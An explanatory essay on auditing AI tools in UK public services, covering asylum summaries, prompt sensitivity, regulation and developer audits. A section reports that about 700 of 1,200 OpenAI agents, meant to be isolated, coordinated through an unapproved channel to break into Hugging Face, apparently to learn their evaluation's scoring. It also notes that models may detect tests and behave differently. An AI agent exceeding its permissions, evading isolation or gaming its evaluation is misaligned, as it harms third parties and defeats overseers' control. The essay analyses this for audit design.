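The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers in the pilot who had summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that summaries save time only to the extent that they replace the transcript. This is a little too strong, since a reader who knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything,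 and caseworkers described the summary as a refresher. But the evaluation relied on caseworkers' own reports of their work, so it can't show how much of each transcript they read.

The barring service's tool links each point in a summary to its source document, so a caseworker can quickly catch a statement that the evidence doesn't support. The asylum summaries in the pilot had no such links, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Even good citations don't reveal omissions, because omitted information has no link to follow. The barring service also runs automated checks on whether the summary follows from the passages that the tool retrieved, but Illingworth points out that a summary could miss a whole page of the referral and still pass them all.

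Omissions are therefore the counterpart of missed cases, and they can go unchallenged in the same way. If the barring service intends to bar someone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so a teaching assistant who looks dangerous because of a bad summary has a chance to object. But nobody gets an equivalent letter if a summary leaves out the worst allegation and the caseworker closes the case.

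Asylum claimants could usefully check the AI summaries of their interviews, since they know what they said. They can correct the interview record, but the Home Office doesn't show them the summary or tell them it used AI. Sending the summary to the claimant's lawyer with the transcript would cost little, although claimants without a lawyer might need a translation.

### What the agencies tested

The barring service first tried its tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. It has not published an accuracy figure. Even if all 140 summaries had been free of serious omissions, the true rate of such omissions could still be about 2% (three divided by 140). At 1,200 referrals a month, about 26 summaries a month would have serious omissions.

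The Home Office's pilot had a comparison group, and quality checks found that decisions were about as good with summaries as without them. However, specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information, so the pilot can't show how good decisions would be if caseworkers received those summaries too.

*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. According to a freedom-of-information reply cited by Illingworth, 139 of 203 summaries passed and 45 (22%) failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Summaries that failed or raised concerns went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

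The 203 summaries the specialists checked are enough for a rough estimate, though the campaigners object that this is too few. If the specialists chose them at random, the margin of error on the 22% is about six points. But the check doesn't help claimants whose summaries weren't included.

The marking scheme is a bigger weakness. Specialists score each summary on five criteria, but it fails only if they find it unhelpful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score there can't make it fail. The Home Office's failure rate therefore doesn't count omissions, the mistakes caseworkers are least able to notice. It also isn't comparable with the pilot's 9%, which did include missing information.

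### A better test of summaries

A blind re-review would work better. An experienced caseworker would read the transcript first and list the facts that matter to the claim, then open the summary and check which were missing. Reviewing 1,000 summaries at two hours each would take 2,000 hours.

Illingworth estimates that the Home Office handled roughly 70,000 cases in the four months. If the tool saved 23 minutes on each, it saved nearly 27,000 hours, and the audit would use only about 7% of that time. Reading every transcript in full to validate every summary would use all of it.

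The Home Office could test whether omissions affect decisions by withholding the summary in a random set of cases, as the Colorado county did with its risk scores. A panel would then assess the decisions in both groups without knowing which had summaries. The Home Office could also give caseworkers closed files with summaries that leave out a decisive fact, and count how many find it in the transcript. Appeals are less useful, because a tribunal can overturn a refusal for many reasons and applicants don't appeal when they are granted asylum.

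The Home Office already checks every month whether caseworkers read all the evidence. That check doesn't cover the summary, so it can't show whether caseworkers with bad summaries make worse decisions.

### Similar accuracy, different answers

An accuracy test can also hide how much a language model's output depends on its settings. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested GPT-4o, which Open Rights Group says both of the Home Office's asylum tools use. The model sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and Yorke compared the results with labels from human coders. Yorke tested eight versions of the set-up, which varied in ways such as whether the instructions included examples or asked for reasoning before the answer.

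All eight versions were about equally accurate, matching between 68.2% and 70.3% of the human coders' labels. But 24.3% of the questions got different labels from different versions. For instance, five versions put an MP's question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, as the human coders had, and three put it under social welfare. Either label is reasonable, but an official who counted questions by topic would get a different picture of what Parliament cared about depending on the version used.

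Agreement between versions did not guarantee accuracy. For 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same label, but the human coders gave a different one. An agency that uses a language model to check another copy of the same model should expect shared mistakes of this kind.

Yorke also tested sending officers only the outputs with low confidence scores, a popular way to save their time. With the same cut-off, the share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the version. An agency with 100,000 outputs would therefore have between 900 and 41,000 to review. In the version that sent 0.9% for review, the remaining labels were right 68.7% of the time, compared with 68.5% for all its labels, so the rule was almost useless for finding errors. This may be partly due to how Yorke extracted the scores, since some could come from a point in the text before the final answer. An agency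 could easily make the same mistake without its officers having any way to know.

A supplier can also raise its reported accuracy without improving the tool. When Yorke dropped every question on which the versions disagreed, the main version's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed. Auditors should therefore ask which cases a developer left out of its tests.

The experiment covered one model and one sorting task, so its percentages don't apply to asylum summaries. But it is good evidence that an agency should repeat its tests after changing the instructions. Even across five runs with identical settings, the label changed at least once for 5.4% of the questions.

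Yorke then analysed 37 UK and EU documents on how public bodies should use AI. The documents generally call for testing and human oversight but leave agencies and suppliers to choose the measures and pass marks. A UK testing framework gives the example of requiring reviewers to find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. Whether the asylum summaries would meet this standard depends on which ones count as failures. At the first review 68% passed, or 78% if all 19 unexplained ones are counted as passes. The figure is 85% if only the 30 that failed twice count as failures and all 30 came from the 203 summaries.

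### Keeping the record and opening it to others

Auditors can reconstruct a summary only if the agency keeps the source documents, the exact instructions to the model, the model version and the text the caseworker saw. If the tool searches the file first, as the barring service's does, the agency should also keep the retrieved passages.

Record-keeping is easy to get wrong. Yorke lost the raw outputs of the original experiment when somebody deleted the cloud environment that stored them. The later runs used the supplier's general name for the model instead of a dated version. As a result, nobody can tell whether some of the differences came from the settings or from changes to the model.

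*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident record for agencies that use language models to help assess grant applications. The model would run in a sealed part of a computer chip, which would sign a record of the model, the scoring rules, the input and the output. An auditor could then confirm that the agency used the approved model on the right document and that nobody altered the result, while the scoring rules would stay hidden from applicants. The system would also record signs that an application contains hidden instructions to the model. Bicakci states that such a record can't prove that an evaluation was fair or correct. Auditors would have reliable material to work from, but they would still have to reread the applications.

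The Home Office's tools have had little outside scrutiny. According to Open Rights Group, the department has no plans for an independent audit and has not published the instructions that control the summaries. The barring service published its record on the government's register of algorithms, but neither Home Office tool is listed there. Much of what the public knows about them comes from written questions by two MPs, ministers' letters and freedom-of-information requests.

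The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors the Home Office, may inspect its OpenAI-based asylum tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the inspector has asked campaigners for more information while choosing next year's inspections. The inspectorate had already found that one tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. The Home Office says it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations.

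There is also a legal reason to test the tools properly. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, an opinion it commissioned from barristers, argues that the Home Office has a heightened duty to inquire into the tools' accuracy because mistakes can send people back to torture. The argument extends the *Tameside* duty of reasonable inquiry from the facts of one case to the reliability of the tool. The opinion is advice to a campaign group and is not legally binding. Still, the department would find it hard to argue that it had made reasonable inquiries if its tests could not fail a summary for leaving out the main facts.

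### Who can audit a developer?

The barring service and the Home Office each use a language model for one job, but the developer of such a model sells it for thousands of jobs and knows little about most of them. Rules for auditing developers are newer than rules for auditing agencies, and many have been promised but are not yet in place.

The strongest powers belong to the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if a model may pose serious risks across the EU, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. They can ask for access to the model and its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission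 can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's National Audit Office has no comparable power to stop a department's system.

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law.

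Some companies have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators and committed his company to having them. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. Embedded evaluators could see problems that outside testers would miss. Their usefulness will depend largely on who chooses them, which records they can read and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

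State legislators have also considered AI audits, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer could have used the certificate in its defence if sued over harm. This would give developers a reason to seek an audit, but also to prefer a lenient auditor. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of misconduct.

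### Reviewing 1,200 agents after the event

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills. The models worked as agents, meaning they could take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

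In August, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation calculated its scores, and less at stealing the answers.

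METR's review was a system audit with no officer validation before it. METR could reconstruct what happened across the whole group of agents, which a reviewer of a single agent would probably have missed. But its findings came more than a month after the attack and could only help to prevent the next one, whereas a benefits agency that wrongly stops a payment can at least pay the money back.

At one minute each, 70,000 messages and files take about 1,170 hours to read. Reading them all during the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, would have required 49 people working eight hours a day for all three days. The agents' own logs would have added far more reading.

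Random sampling would have been much quicker because the misconduct was so widespread. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, so a random sample of five would have had a 99% chance of including at least one participant. A reviewer would still have needed to read the right part of that agent's log in time and understand it, but could then have stopped the whole run.

### Where the comparison with risk scores fails

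Auditors can count a benefits model's false flags and missed cases, but a general-purpose model has no such categories of error. It may write a poem, correct a tax form and explain a diagnosis, and auditors have no common outcome for comparing these tasks. People would also disagree about the right answer to many requests.

Auditors can get around this by choosing a specific task and harm. They could measure how often an agent exceeds its permissions while repairing software, or how often a model leaves a material fact out of a summary. Each rate would describe only one use under one set of instructions, and Yorke's results suggest that a small change in the instructions can alter many individual answers. Open-ended tasks are even harder to audit, because an agent with two days and an internet connection can cause harms that no auditor thought to count.

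Volume is a problem for public bodies as well as developers. An average British fraud case now involves more than 4 million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. One person reading a document a minute would need about 44 years to finish. The government wants police to use AI to sort and summarise such material. Officers can't check the AI's work on every document, but they can read a random sample of what the software set aside.

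Sampling is much less helpful for rare disasters. If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations with a model and find nothing dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have 1,000 dangerous ones. Auditors can examine more of the conversations that look risky, but then they depend on the software that picked them out, which must itself be checked against a random control sample.

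Seeded cases are also less reliable because a model, unlike an officer, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, so a good result could be misleading. If METR is right, the agents in July were trying to learn how their test was scored, so they evidently had information that it was a test. Auditors should therefore also check records of ordinary use, which raises questions about users' privacy that artificial tests don't.

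An auditor of a developer also depends heavily on the company for access. The Dutch Court of Audit could enter government offices and examine nine algorithms there. A private evaluator sees the model versions and logs the company provides, and may want to be invited back. The Commission's powers reduce this dependence in the EU, but its experts would still need the company's staff to explain how the system works.

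The table applies each part of the practice to both kinds of system.

| Part of the practice | Language models in public services | General-purpose models and their developers |
|---|---|---|
| A named person who answers | Yes. A caseworker decides each case, and a senior official can answer for the tool | For the system only. An executive can answer for a release, but no officer checks each output |
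| A complete record | Yes, if the agency keeps the documents, instructions, model version and summary | Partly. A developer can log its own service, but not copies that others run |
| Power to stop the system | Yes. Staff can go back to reading files without summaries | Partly. A developer can shut down its own service, but can't recall copies that people have downloaded |
| Random sampling | Yes. It is the best way to measure omissions | Good for common faults, weak for rare and serious ones |
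| Comparison with outcomes | Partly. Auditors can compare summaries with their sources, and decisions made with and without them | Only for a particular task with an agreed right answer |
| An independent auditor | Yes. Existing inspectorates and audit offices can examine the agency | Depends on the developer's permission, unless a law gives the auditor access |
| Published findings | Yes, without personal details | Partly. Security and trade secrets limit what auditors can publish |

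One of the three models the barring service already uses is an OpenAI model that anyone may download and run. Amazon hosts it for the service. OpenAI can't switch it off, but the barring service can stop using it, so the public body's power to stop is more dependable than the developer's.

### Does review come too late?

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, thinks this kind of review happens at the wrong stage. By the time an official reviews an output, somebody has already chosen the system's goal, data and trade-offs. Many bad results come from systems that work as designed, so a reviewer who looks for malfunctions won't find the cause. Santoro counts audits among the checks that come too late, and would set limits in advance on what a system may optimise, which data it may use and when it may act without a person.

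The Dutch rule on repaying childcare benefit and the IRS's choice of which errors to look for partly support his argument, because nobody reviewing a single file could have corrected either.

But Santoro's main example is an invented city and management system, and his real examples are less convincing. One is the child-welfare score in Allegheny County, where call workers resisted many of the wrong scores. A good audit also starts with the choices he worries about, since its first two steps are to define the harm and check what the model learned to predict. Limits set in advance need auditing too. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, and only an investigation established how completely that limit had failed.

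### The skills and powers that audits need

A more practical objection is that many public bodies can't do this work because they are short of specialists and often buy systems they can't inspect. In the United States, hundreds of public bodies ask suppliers to fill in a standard form with 23 questions about their AI product. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who supplied, wrote or used them. Agencies wanted evidence for judging risks, while suppliers often treated the form as marketing or a formality. The answers frequently lacked the detail about design and testing that an agency would need.

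Kuehnert and colleagues still see some value in the forms as a way to start a conversation, as long as the agency follows up with tests or an outside evaluation. An agency has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it could refuse to buy a tool unless the supplier agrees to keep dated model versions, hand over logs and give notice of changes.

Legal powers are uneven too. According to Yorke, Britain's official template for transparency records lets an agency leave the model's specification blank for some off-the-shelf products. The borders inspector can examine how the Home Office uses its summaries, but does not monitor OpenAI. The government's guidance on AI also has limited force. Open Rights Group says the Home Office confirmed that it did not follow the guidance's principles for the asylum tools, and mentioned the pilots when explaining why.

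This objection is strongest against audits of a model's inner workings or its developer, and much weaker against audits of what a tool does in one office. The Home Office can measure how often asylum summaries leave out important facts without knowing how GPT-4o works, because it has the transcripts, the summaries and people who understand asylum claims. A statistician would have to draw the sample and calculate the margin of error, but one statistician could do this for several agencies.

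For the same reason, system audits can be useful even when officers can't check every output. Officers at the invented benefits agency never checked its unflagged claims, and a random sample was still useful. A small council with a summarising tool could start with 200 closed files and two experienced caseworkers, who would need about 400 hours at two hours a file. An audit of the company that built the model would need that company's logs, and outside the EU an auditor will usually have to ask for them.
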